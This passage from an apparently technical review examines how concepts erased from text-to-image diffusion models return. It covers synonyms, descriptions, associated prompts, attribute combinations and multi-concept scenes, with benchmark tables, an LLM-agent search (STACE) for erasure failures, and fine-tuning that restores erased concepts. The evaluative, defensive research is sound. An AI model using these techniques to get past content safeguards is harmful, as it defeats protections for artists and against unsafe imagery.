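The TINA+ column is almost flat and does not rise and fall with the other column. The two should move together if both measure how much knowledge of churches remains in the models. All seven methods may leave nearly all the visual knowledge in place, or TINA+ may mostly measure a general ability to reproduce pictures, which all seven models have.

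Low scores in the retraining column are also ambiguous. Polowczyk and colleagues trained their adapter on the denoising network, but they describe AdvUnlearn as editing the text encoder. An adapter in one part of the model may struggle to compensate for damage in another, so a low score may reflect a badly placed adapter and doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

In one experiment, Polowczyk and colleagues tried to separate recall from new learning by training the adapter on pictures from only one half of an erased category. The other half also returned, which they interpret as recall because the training pictures didn't show it. This is a useful check, but a model never trained on the category might also generalise from one half to the other.

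*Opt-In Art* (2024) trained a text-to-image model only on photographs, with no paintings, drawings or illustrations, and then trained a small adapter on a few examples of an artist's work. In user studies and automatic evaluations, the adapted model imitated the artist's style about as well as models trained on huge collections that included art. So a Van Gogh style that returns after a few minutes of fine-tuning could be newly learnt. The experiment didn't include erased models, and it covered only styles, so it doesn't show whether a church or a horse is as easy to teach.

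### What survives without the missing control

TINA+ is the only one of these erasure tests with a control network that had never learnt the concept, but that network was entirely untrained. The other studies mainly compare erased models with each other or with the unedited model. An obvious reason is that a version of Stable Diffusion that had never learnt the concept would need its own full training run. Training a smaller generator twice, once with pictures of horses and once without, would take less compute. The tester could erase horses from the first model and then give both models the same inverted pictures or the same few minutes of fine-tuning. If horses then appeared in 90% of the erased model's images and 85% of the other model's, only the five-point difference would count as evidence that the erased model had kept some knowledge of horses.

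Even without that comparison, the fine-tuning studies show that anyone who has the weights of an ESD or UCE model and a few pictures can restore many of the erased concepts within minutes. A company that publishes weights may care more about this than about whether the model remembered the concept or learnt it again. Differences between methods are also somewhat informative, since the same pictures and amount of training restored parachutes in some models but not in others.

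A separate argument for latent knowledge needs no probe. Some methods, such as ESD-x and UCE, change only weights in the cross-attention layers. They leave all other weights unchanged, including those in the self-attention layers, which can also store a concept's features. If an edit changes only the text encoder, the denoising network is still the original one, so reconnecting the original encoder restores the unedited model exactly. Latent knowledge is therefore certain in this second case, however few churches the edited model draws. The argument is weaker for methods that retrain the whole denoising network, and it doesn't show how easily a user could reach the knowledge with a text prompt.

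Prompts in ordinary language avoid the main weakness of the picture-based and retraining tests because they neither give the model a picture nor change its weights. But they still supply information in words. A prompt that lists a steeple, a nave and stained glass could lead even a model never trained on churches to produce something like one. A short hint that relies on an association, such as "the place where a village holds its weddings", gives the model much less to build from, so if it produces a church, that is better evidence that it retains information about what churches look like.

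## Does an erased concept return when it is described instead of named?

An erased concept often returns when it is described instead of named. In one test of 79 everyday objects, three erasure methods cut the share of images containing the object to between 1% and 17% when the prompt named it, but the object still appeared in 26% to 38% of images when the prompt described it at length. How much this matters depends on how often the unedited model produces the object from the same description, and on whether the editor wanted to stop the model from responding to the name or from producing the object at all.

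### Four kinds of rewording

Most tests of erasure use a prompt that names the concept, such as "an image of a horse". A synonym replaces the name with another word, such as "steed". A paraphrase keeps the name and changes the sentence around it, as in "a horse galloping over wet sand at dawn". A description omits the name and lists features, such as "a large hoofed animal with a mane and a saddle". An associated context mentions only something that goes with the concept, such as "a jockey nearing the finish line".

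A paraphrase still contains the token "horse", so an edit aimed at that word can act on it, although CLIP's text encoder also adjusts the word's vector based on the words before it. A synonym has its own token, and the edit affects it only if its vector is similar enough to that of the original name. In a description, no single word stands for the horse. Like the earlier hint about village weddings, the jockey prompt is a better test of retained knowledge than the description, because it gives no visual details of a horse.

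### Descriptions of 206 concepts

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is a benchmark that compares prompts naming an erased concept with prompts describing it. It covers 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. ChatGPT wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each concept, under instructions to avoid its name, then expanded them into longer versions. One description of a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". ChatGPT also supplied ten synonyms or nicknames for each concept, except for celebrities and artists. Each prompt produced 30 images, so the short descriptions of objects alone yielded 11,850 images per model.

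Four native English speakers checked 94 of the descriptions. For each one, they chose the matching concept from five options: the right answer, two visually similar concepts and two random ones. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. Accuracy was 100% for objects and logos but 80% for artists' styles. Multiple choice makes this an easy test, because a reader only has to see which option fits best, for example that a wagging tail suits a dog better than a cat.

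The benchmark's score is the percentage of images without the target concept, so the occurrence rate is 100 minus the score. The table shows these rates for objects, in percent, with relative leakage in the last two columns. The Ablating Concepts method trains the model to treat the target's name like a broader word, for instance "cat" like "animal".

| Model | Direct prompt | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Leakage, direct | Leakage, long |
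|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Ablating Concepts | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 0.89 | 1.03 |

MACE seems to erase objects almost perfectly when the prompt names them, but long descriptions still produce them more than a third as often as before the edit. Of the three methods that work (MACE, UCE and ESD), UCE is the worst on direct prompts and the best on long descriptions. Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE do best on indirect prompts, but in their own figures ESD does worst of the three on both short and long descriptions. Ablating Concepts hardly erased the objects even when the prompt named them, so its results on other prompts are not very informative. The same is true of Forget-Me-Not,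 which Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Joining the concept's name to another word, as in "cutecat", had little effect. Wei and colleagues measured relative leakage of 0.12 for ESD, 0.17 for UCE and 0.03 for MACE, close to the figures for direct prompts.

The detector probably missed different shares of objects in the unedited and erased models' images, which would distort these ratios. In its supplement, *EMMA* compares the detector's labels with the researchers' own for images of four kinds of object, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels the two lists share divided by the number that occur in either. The index was 0.97 for the unedited model and averaged 0.68 for ESD, UCE and MACE. If that whole drop came from missed targets, MACE's relative leakage would be about 0.55 instead of 0.38. But the index also falls when the detector correctly finds a backpack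 and wrongly adds a suitcase. The prompts may also account for part of the difference, because the unedited model's images came only from direct prompts, while the erased models' images included some from descriptions.

In the other domains, the unedited model generated the described concept much less often. The table gives the unedited model's occurrence rates in percent, then each method's relative leakage with direct prompts and short descriptions.

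| Domain | Unedited, direct | Unedited, short | ESD, direct | ESD, short | UCE, direct | UCE, short | MACE, direct | MACE, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3 | 70.7 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Artists' styles | 67.8 | 18.6 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Logos | 42.7 | 20.0 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 | 24.7 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
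| Celebrities | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The celebrity ratios for descriptions mean very little because the unedited model drew the right person from only 4% of short descriptions, so a difference of one percentage point changes the ratio by 0.25. The ratios for artists' styles are more informative. MACE's occurrence rate for described styles was 11.6%, compared with 18.6% for the unedited model, a ratio of about 0.62. False positives could inflate this ratio, because an erased model given a description of Van Gogh's brushwork may paint like a similar artist whom the classifier mistakes for him.

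ESD's figures for styles also reflect general damage. After ESD, the classifier recognised other, randomly chosen artists in 31.3% of images generated from prompts that named them, compared with 67.5% before the edit, a ratio of 0.46. The ratio was 0.29 for artists similar to the erased one and 0.35 for the erased style when it was described. The description of the erased artist therefore survived the edit about as well as the names of artists it did not target.

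### Synonyms and the distance from a name

In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) had a language model list other expressions for each target. They counted synonyms and any wording that leads to the same idea, such as a phrase about Walt Disney's first mouse character for "Mickey Mouse". For 20 objects, the unedited model produced the concept from 83.3% of direct prompts and 91.6% of held-out related expressions. After erasure with ESD-x, the rates were 3.3% and 39.9%, so relative leakage was 0.04 for direct prompts and 0.44 for related expressions.

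UCE leaked the erased concept in only 8.4% of images prompted with related expressions. But it also drew neighbouring concepts, such as a cat after dogs were erased, in only 14.6% of images when prompted for them, compared with 80.6% for the unedited model. MACE had a similar leakage rate of 9.1% and still drew the neighbouring concepts in 68.8% of images.

Distances between CLIP's text vectors may explain why an edit can miss a synonym but affect a neighbouring concept. Xue and colleagues measured distances of 0.419 between "dog" and "cat", 0.466 between "dog" and "pig", and 0.539 between "dog" and "guide dog". An edit that spreads outwards from the vector for "dog" would therefore reach cats before guide dogs. Because edits act on many layers, these distances alone can't predict the leakage rate of a particular phrase.

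### "Starry night" and the common nouns

An erased concept can return through its associations. In the best-known case, from *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased Van Gogh's style with SPM and gave the model the prompt "A painting of starry night." The picture still had his style, although the prompt didn't mention him. Unedited models make such associations with objects too. When Fuchi and Takagi prompted Stable Diffusion for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris", it added the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe.

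Their evaluation, EraseEval, covers 11 methods and 18 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote a prompt that evoked it without naming it, and tried again, up to five times, if the unedited model didn't draw the concept. Where this failed for an object, artist or character, Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompt themselves. They scored each prompt $p$ by

$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\bigl(\mathrm{IE}(f(p)),\, \mathrm{IE}(f_C(p))\bigr),$$

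where $f$ is the unedited model, $f_C$ is the erased one, and $\mathrm{IE}$ turns an image into a vector. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two automatic checkers both find the concept in the erased model's image, and 1 otherwise. A high score means that the concept has gone and the rest of the picture has stayed the same.

Even a perfect erasure can't score 1 on $M_2$ if the concept filled most of the original picture, because removing it must change the image, so $M_2$ shouldn't be read as an occurrence rate. An average of exactly zero is easier to interpret, since it means the checkers found the concept every time. For Van Gogh, seven of the 11 methods scored exactly zero, including ESD, MACE and SPM. UCE scored 0.01 and Receler 0.23. SDD scored highest, at 0.58, but it had also ruined the model's response to ordinary prompts. When the prompt did name Van Gogh, all 11 methods scored between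 0.94 and 0.98 on a similar measure that compares captions of the two images.

Using only prompts that work on the unedited model excludes descriptions that never produced the concept. But a prompt qualifies after one success, and Fuchi and Takagi don't report how often each one works on the unedited model, so leakage relative to that model is unknown. If a prompt yields Van Gogh in a fifth of the unedited model's images, an erased model could score well on it by luck.

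In the test with named concepts, GPT-4o put each name into an imaginative sentence, so the test covers paraphrase. ESD scored 0 for cat, dog and frog, so it still drew these animals when the prompt named them. UCE scored 0.97 for cat but only 0.19 for dog, about what it would score if one image in five had no dog. Every method scored above 0.78 for each of the other 15 concepts. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that common nouns such as cat and dog are harder to erase than proper names.

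Their results for other common nouns don't fit that rule, because every method scored at least 0.93 for tench, gas pump and golf ball. These three come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes used in many erasure papers, including in the original test of ESD. Cat, dog and frog come from CIFAR-10, another standard set. An animal like a cat may be hard to erase because of the number of words and situations that lead to it, rather than the grammar of its name.

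The gap between objects and proper names also narrows after accounting for the unedited model's rate. In *CRCE*, related expressions brought back objects in 39.9% of ESD-x's images and fictional characters in only 7.7%, a fivefold difference. But the unedited model drew objects from 91.6% of those expressions and characters from only 30.1%. Relative leakage, the ratio of the two rates, is therefore 0.44 for objects and 0.26 for characters, less than a twofold difference. For celebrities it is 0.60, higher than for objects. Proper names look safer partly because describing them is less likely to work even on the unedited model.

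### Agents that search for failures

A fixed list of prompts can reveal only the failures its writers thought of. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with a team of language-model agents called STACE. One agent uses summaries of published research to propose a strategy for testing whether the concept is still in the model. A critic assesses how new and feasible the strategy is, and the first agent revises it. Another agent turns the revised strategy into code that generates ten images, and a vision-language model checks each one for the concept. A summary of the outcome is used in the next round. Ten rounds produce 100 images per concept.

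After ESD erased a concept, it still appeared in 51.1% of STACE's images, averaged over ten concepts. The average was 77% for three objects (airplane, bird and dog), 52% for three artists' styles and 19% for two fictional characters. When GPT-5 was asked directly for prompts that would expose a failure, the erased concept appeared in 12.6% of images, averaged over the same ten concepts.

For familiar objects, STACE's search was less effective than a list of plain related expressions modeled on *CRCE*. The list brought back airplanes in 94% of images and dogs in 90%, compared with 80% and 60% for STACE. STACE was much more effective for styles, recovering Van Gogh's in 90% of images, compared with 32% for the list.

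Xue, Chen and colleagues compare erasure methods by a looser measure, the share of strategies that succeed at least once in ten images. The table gives averages in percent.

| Method | Objects | Artists' styles | Characters | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 93 | 67 | 25 | 68 |
| SPM | 87 | 57 | 35 | 68 |
| UCE | 80 | 60 | 0 | 57 |
| SalUn | 83 | 47 | 35 | 50 |
| MACE | 40 | 40 | 10 | 34 |

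Counting a strategy as successful if any one of its images shows the concept makes rare erasure failures look common, as did taking the best of 24 images in the extra-noise test. If each image independently had a 5% chance of showing the concept, 40% of strategies would succeed. A chance of about 11% would produce an average of 68%. False alarms are magnified in the same way. A checker that wrongly detected the concept in 2% of images would make 18% of strategies look successful, so the lowest figures in the table could be entirely due to errors.

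For ESD, the actual inflation was smaller, from 51.1% of images to 68% of strategies, because many strategies worked repeatedly. The success rate rose from 60% to 90% for dogs and from 40% to 90% for Andy Warhol's style. For Van Gogh, it fell from 90% of images to 70% of strategies. This can't happen in a single run, because failed strategies contribute no successful images, so 70% of strategies can supply at most 70% of the images. The two measures must come from different runs, and results vary a good deal between runs. For Picasso's style, 40% of strategies succeeded in the main experiment and 10% in a separate one.

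STACE's success rates also don't measure the effect of rewording alone, because its agents can write code and use inputs other than text. Xue, Chen and colleagues report no results for the same strategies on the unedited model. Their search is good evidence that erasure can fail, including for styles that a simple list of phrases seldom recovers, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

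### Did the model only do what the user asked?

A fair objection to tests such as EMMA is that they count ordinary competence as a failure of erasure, because a model that draws a dog from a description of a dog has followed its instructions.

Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of the edit. An artist may mainly want to stop people from getting imitations by typing the artist's name. Only direct prompts matter for that purpose, and MACE's 1.4% on objects would be close to success. Such an edit does much the same job as a word filter.

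If the goal is to keep a concept out of images even when a user asks for it, the relevant figure is the raw occurrence rate, because an unwanted object in 29.5% of images is a problem however often the unedited model produced it. If the goal is to remove the model's knowledge of the concept, another comparison is needed, with a model that has never seen the concept but receives the same description.

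*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing content in a model's outputs, and argues that neither guarantees the other. A generator retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still combine what it learned from other data into something that resembles him. The paper gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data showed Mickey Mouse only in personal photographs, and prints a picture that the model generated from his name.

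*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that if a user puts forgotten knowledge back into the prompt, a language model behaves as if it had never forgotten it. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning, which fully removes the influence of chosen training data, can't regulate content without a filter. The argument also applies to image generators when a prompt describes nearly the whole picture. Any competent generator could draw a stop sign from "a red octagon on a pole with four white letters", and an edit that prevented this would have to damage its ability to draw octagons, poles or the colour red. But the description of the loyal companion with a wagging tail leaves the model to supply the fur, snout and four legs.

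The objection fails for the prompt "a painting of starry night". The user asked for a night sky, not for Van Gogh, and a painter could paint one in many other ways. The erased model still returned what the editor had tried to remove, though the user hadn't requested it.

### Where a concept ends

An editor who wants to prevent pictures of a concept has to decide what the concept includes. *CRCE* treats "Siamese cat" as part of the erased concept "cat" and "puppy" as part of "dog", and *EMMA* lists "kitten" among the variants of "cat". These are kinds of cat and dog, not synonyms. An editor who erases a general class usually wants its members gone too, and has to make the same decision about "car" when erasing "vehicle". *GRACE* (2026) erases a specific character, Snoopy, and counts it as a success that the model still draws ordinary dogs.

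Bogen and colleagues think no boundary for Spiderman is obviously right. Excluding every copyrighted image still leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Excluding spiders, comic books and everything red and blue would probably work, but it would remove far more than the editor intended. US copyright law has no formula either. Courts judge case by case whether two works are substantially similar, and copying a colour scheme may be harmless for one work even if it causes trouble for another.

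An artist's style is even harder to define. *CleanVideo* (2026), a method for video generators, gives instructions for rewriting prompts that treat brushwork, palette and famous motifs as references to a style, but preserve the subject. For example, sunflowers with thick brushstrokes become sunflowers in natural light. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) instead lists "Starry Night scene", "sunflower painting" and "cypress trees" as labels separate from the one with Van Gogh's name. A picture could then stop matching the label with his name and still match "Starry Night scene".

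A concept may not have a natural boundary inside the model. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) measured how much each component of a generator contributes to erasing a concept. It reports that the contributions are spread over more components for artists' styles than for objects or celebrities, so a few strong interventions capture less of a style.

Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and whether the answer must be the same in reverse. They consider the ideal result unclear and say current methods couldn't control erasure that precisely. Measured leakage also depends on how broadly a tester defines the style. A tester who counts any swirling night sky as Van Gogh will find more leakage in the same images than one who looks for his brushwork.

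## Does it return when it is combined with other objects, attributes or styles?

An erased object often returns when a prompt combines its name with other words. In tests of six erasure methods, the erased objects still appeared in 23% to 34% of images from prompts such as "a small red wooden car", compared with 93% before the edits. Erasure methods struggle more with scenes that contain several erased concepts. In one benchmark, the best method removed both targets from about half of the scenes with two cartoon characters, and no method removed all the targets from even a tenth of the scenes with three objects.

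Researchers use the term "compositional erasure" for several different tasks. An editor may erase horses and then check whether they return in blended prompts, such as "a small red horse". Another may erase both horses and churches and test the model on scenes that contain both. A third may want to remove only horses in Van Gogh's style, while keeping photographs of horses and Van Gogh's sunflowers. An edit that removed every horse would do well on the first task but fail the third, because it would also remove horses from photographs.

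### Cars, red cars and vehicles

The most detailed test of blended prompts is the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025). It arranges 79 everyday objects in a tree under 11 broad classes, so "car" and "bicycle" come under "vehicle". Below each object are variants that combine three sizes, three colours and three materials. A prompt can leave out any of these attributes, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the benchmark has 5,056 in all.

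Saha and colleagues applied UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. They counted an erasure as complete only if it removed all 64 variants of the object. They checked the images with CLIP and three vision-language models, which gave similar results. The table shows the CLIP results, all in percent except the relative leakage. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, of whether an attribute of the erased object moves to another object.

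| Model | Erased object, all variants | Relative leakage | Objects meant to be kept | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 1.00 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 0.32 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 0.25 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 0.31 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 0.37 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 0.35 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 0.27 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

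The edits also made the models worse at drawing objects that weren't meant to be erased, so general damage probably explains part of the drop in the first column. After ESD, the model drew the erased object in 32.8% of images and the other objects in 53.9%, so the erased object appeared about 60% as often as the others.

Erasure worked best when the prompt was the concept's name alone and became less reliable as the prompt differed more from it. For example, after an edit to erase "bird", the models no longer drew a bird for "a bird" but still drew one for "a red bird".

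Some objects look much easier to erase than others partly because the unedited model seldom produced them recognisably. After SPM, teddy bears appeared four times as often as forks (85.9% of images against 21.4%). But the unedited model also produced teddy bears more often (97.4% against 37.3%), so relative leakage was 0.88 for teddy bears and 0.57 for forks.

Erasing a broad class had little effect on its members. Saha and colleagues erased each class name, such as "vehicle", then prompted for members, such as "a car" or "a red car", and checked whether the image contained a vehicle. In seven of the 11 classes (vehicles, outdoor objects, animals, sports equipment, food, furniture and appliances), the class still appeared in more than 80% of images after every erasure method. The unedited model's rates for these classes were between 88% and 97%, and relative leakage was at least 0.92. For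 vehicles, the rate was 95.7% before the edit and between 91.6% and 95.4% after it.

The rates were lower for accessories and electronics, at 75% to 82%, and lowest for the "kitchen" and "indoor" classes, at 57% to 66%. "Kitchen" and "indoor" are places rather than kinds of object, so the detector may have been responding to the background as well as the cup or book. If so, an edit that removed the kitchen around a cup would have lowered the score without removing the cup.

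These results show that erasing the name of a class of objects doesn't remove the class, at least with these methods. The edits targeted only the word "vehicle", so the results don't show that the models kept hidden knowledge of cars despite an attempt to remove it.

### A colour that moves to another object

Attribute leakage occurs when a property of the erased concept appears on an unrelated object. To measure it, Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and then named a second object without one, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of images. After the edits, the rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher.

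Size contributes to this increase but is hard to interpret. After "couch" was erased, the share of images with a "large" donut, as classified by CLIP, rose from 32% to between 74% and 83%. Without a couch in the picture, the donut can fill more of the frame, so it may look large even if the model has not applied the word "large" to it. Colour is clearer evidence. Colours appeared on the wrong object in 20.4% of the unedited model's images and in 45.5% to 50.1% after erasure with UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM.

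A blue plant doesn't show that the model retains the concept of a couch, because the blue came from the prompt. The edit has weakened the noun but left its adjective in place, and the model may apply the adjective to whatever it draws. A useful control would give the unedited model a prompt without the noun, such as "something blue and a potted plant". If it produced as many blue plants as the edited model, the leakage would be an ordinary mistake in matching words to objects.

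The way cross-attention weights are calculated may explain this. In each image region, the weights across all the words must add up to 1. Suppose that in the region where the couch would form, "couch" has a score of 2, "blue" has 1 and "plant" has 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an edit lowers the score for "couch" to −2, the weights become 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26. The weight on "blue" nearly triples although its score hasn't changed, so a plant that extends into this region could be blue.

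Real prompts also have a marker at the start, which can absorb some of this attention. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025) observed in *Concept Corrector* that this marker takes a large share when the other words match a region poorly. So the example shows how attention could move to "blue", but not that it does.

Saha and colleagues' attention maps fit this explanation. In one case, the attention for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. They also found that in methods that failed more often, the attention for the erased object's name was more scattered across the image. This is surprising, because in an unedited model the attention for "horse" is concentrated on the horse. After a failed erasure, the horse still appears but the attention for its name is scattered, so other words or the self-attention layers may contribute to drawing it. The evidence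 is only a correlation across a few methods. A direct test would change the attention while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and measure how often the horse appears.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) treats the problem as part of the erasure task. It proposes a text-side correction that selects the phrase to erase and keeps the remaining attributes attached to the right objects.

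### Why might extra words bring an object back?

Many edits are trained mainly on short prompts that contain little besides the concept's name. Because CLIP adjusts a word's vector based on the words before it, an edit trained on "a car" may not fully apply to "car" in "a red car". *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why concepts return under related wordings. It argues that methods such as ESD and AdvUnlearn remain tied to the prompts used during erasure.

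Saha and colleagues erased an object together with all 63 of its variants with attributes, either in a single edit or one after another. The single edit covered every wording in the test, but the models still drew couches, so missing wordings can't be the whole explanation. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better. A single edit may have to compromise between 64 targets, while a long series of edits may push the weights further from their original values. The comparison measured only how often the erased object appeared, so some of the advantage of the longer series could come from general damage to the model.

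Another possible explanation is that the rest of the scene leads the model to draw the erased object. A saddle, a stable and a jockey in a prompt can all make a horse more likely to appear, even if the edit has weakened the effect of the word "horse". The earlier results for descriptions and associations make this plausible, but SEE can't test it, because sizes, colours and materials don't suggest any particular object. An experiment could test it by naming the erased horse in two sets of prompts, one with stables and saddles and the other with pianos and bookshelves, and comparing the relative leakage.

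### Several erased concepts in one scene

Tests of models with many erased concepts usually look for one concept at a time. In *Mosaic*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) instead put two or three erased concepts in the same scene. Their benchmark, CoME-Bench, has about 28,000 prompts that combine ten cartoon characters, such as Snoopy and Pikachu, with ten objects, such as a fox, a train and a baobab tree. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching generator, drew every requested concept with three different random seeds. The unedited model should therefore usually draw all the concepts in these prompts, so if a character is missing after the edit, the edit is probably the cause.

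Their method, also called Mosaic, starts with a separate adapter for each concept. At every sampling step covered by the method, the unedited model and each adapted model predict a velocity. The size of the difference

$$D_t^{(i)} = \lVert v_t^{\text{base}} - v_t^{(i)} \rVert_2$$

shows where the adapter for concept $i$ is changing the picture. These differences are concentrated around the erased object, especially in the early and middle steps. Mosaic turns them into masks, uses each adapter's prediction inside its own mask, and leaves the rest of the image to the unedited model. This takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

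Ko and colleagues compared Mosaic with a version of MACE adapted to FLUX and with EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for such models. For EraseAnything, they averaged the adapters into one, so when there are two, each contributes at half strength. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), adding the adapters together often removes too much or damages the model's general knowledge, so its method also averages them.

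The table gives the percentage of successful erasures. The last column is a rough estimate of how often Mosaic's adapters would remove every target if they didn't interfere with one another. It multiplies the success rates that Ko and colleagues measured for each concept erased alone, then averages the products over all possible combinations.

| Erased concepts in the scene | MACE | EraseAnything | Mosaic | Estimate without interference |
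|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 29 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| One character, one object | 21 | 3 | 34 | 53 |
| Two objects | 13 | 1 | 24 | 33 |
| Three characters | 23 | 3 | 25 | 74 |
| Two characters, one object | 22 | 1 | 23 | 48 |
| One character, two objects | 15 | 1 | 14 | 30 |
| Three objects | 8 | 0 | 8 | 19 |

These figures may overstate how well erasure works, because Ko and colleagues told the vision-language model that checked the images to count a partly visible or ambiguous concept as absent.

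Objects are hard to erase even on their own. The single-concept success rate averaged 91% for characters and 58% for objects, and was only 16% for wolves. Ko and colleagues cite this difficulty to explain the poor results in scenes with several objects. But Mosaic also falls short of the estimate in the last column, most of all with three characters, where it succeeded 25% of the time compared with an expected 74%. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that success means removing every target and that the adapters fail independently. Still, the gap suggests that combining the adapters causes a further problem. The masks may be responsible, since Ko and colleagues found that the overlap between mask and object sometimes varied widely even for the same concept.

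Mosaic's masks don't work for artists' styles because a style affects the whole picture, leaving no separate region in which to apply the adapter.

Meng and colleagues also tested prompts with two or more erased elements on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, which were Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE and their own method, Concept Corrector. SAFREE removes the parts of the prompt's vectors that point toward the erased concepts. Concept Corrector estimates the finished image at two points during sampling and uses a vision-language model to check for the erased concepts. If it finds one, it replaces attention to that concept with attention to a substitute, such as a balloon in place of a bird.

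All three methods erased the same six concepts for the tests with one of those concepts per prompt and the tests with several, so the tests differ mainly in their prompts. The unedited model often failed to draw everything in the more complicated prompts. For example, birds appeared in only 38% of its images. The table therefore gives relative leakage. It omits couches, which the unedited model drew in only 11 of the 200 images.

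| Concept | Safe Latent Diffusion, one concept | Safe Latent Diffusion, several | SAFREE, one concept | SAFREE, several | Concept Corrector, one concept | Concept Corrector, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Monet's style | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Adding more erased concepts to the prompt doesn't always increase leakage. With SAFREE, relative leakage more than doubled for both painters' styles, but with Safe Latent Diffusion it fell for all three concepts. Concept Corrector did well on both single-concept and multi-concept prompts, perhaps because it checks the image and so depends less on how the words interact. The multi-concept test used only 100 prompts, with two images from each, so small differences between these ratios mean little.

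### Removing only the combination

An editor who wants to remove horses in Van Gogh's style but keep horses and the style needs the model to respond to the pair differently from either part. The earlier two-dimensional example of UCE shows why this is difficult. Let the vector for "horse" be $(1,0)$, the vector for Van Gogh's style be $(0,1)$, and the vector for the two together be $(1,1)$. Since UCE multiplies every vector by the same matrix $W$,

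$$W(1,1) = W(1,0) + W(0,1).$$

If the horse and the style each keep their original output, the combination must keep its output too. An editor who nevertheless asks for the combination to produce zero, and for both parts to stay the same, gets the least-squares compromise

$$W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit shrinks the combination's output to $(1/3, 1/3)$, a third of its original size, but doesn't fully remove it. The edit also damages both parts of the pair. The horse's output becomes $(2/3, -1/3)$, which is weaker than before and points away from Van Gogh's style.

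A real text encoder doesn't just add vectors, so some of its output can distinguish the combination from its parts, but this depends on word order. In "a horse in Van Gogh's style", CLIP gives "horse" the same vector as in "a horse in Monet's style", because the word comes before the artist's name. An edit to the cross-attention matrices therefore can't treat the two prompts differently at "horse" and has to rely on the vectors of later words.

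Tests on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in many styles, show the same kind of damage. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of pairs such as dogs in a cartoon style. The table shows, in percent, how often each method removed the pair and how often it kept related images.

| Method | Pair removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated pairs kept |
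|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

ESD removed most of the cartoon dogs, but it also removed nearly all other cartoon subjects and most dogs in other styles. The edited model still drew 84.4% of unrelated pairs, so the effect was more like erasing dogs and cartoons separately than breaking the whole model.

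SAeUron and SAEParate use a sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents the image model's activations with a few active features from a large set. To remove a pair of object and style, such as cartoon dogs, they suppress the features most closely associated with it. SAeUron trains the autoencoder mainly to reconstruct activations accurately, which lets different concepts share features, so suppressing the features for cartoon dogs can also damage cartoon flowers. Kim and colleagues' SAEParate adds a training loss that groups activations for the same pair and separates them from those for other pairs, especially pairs that share the object or the style.

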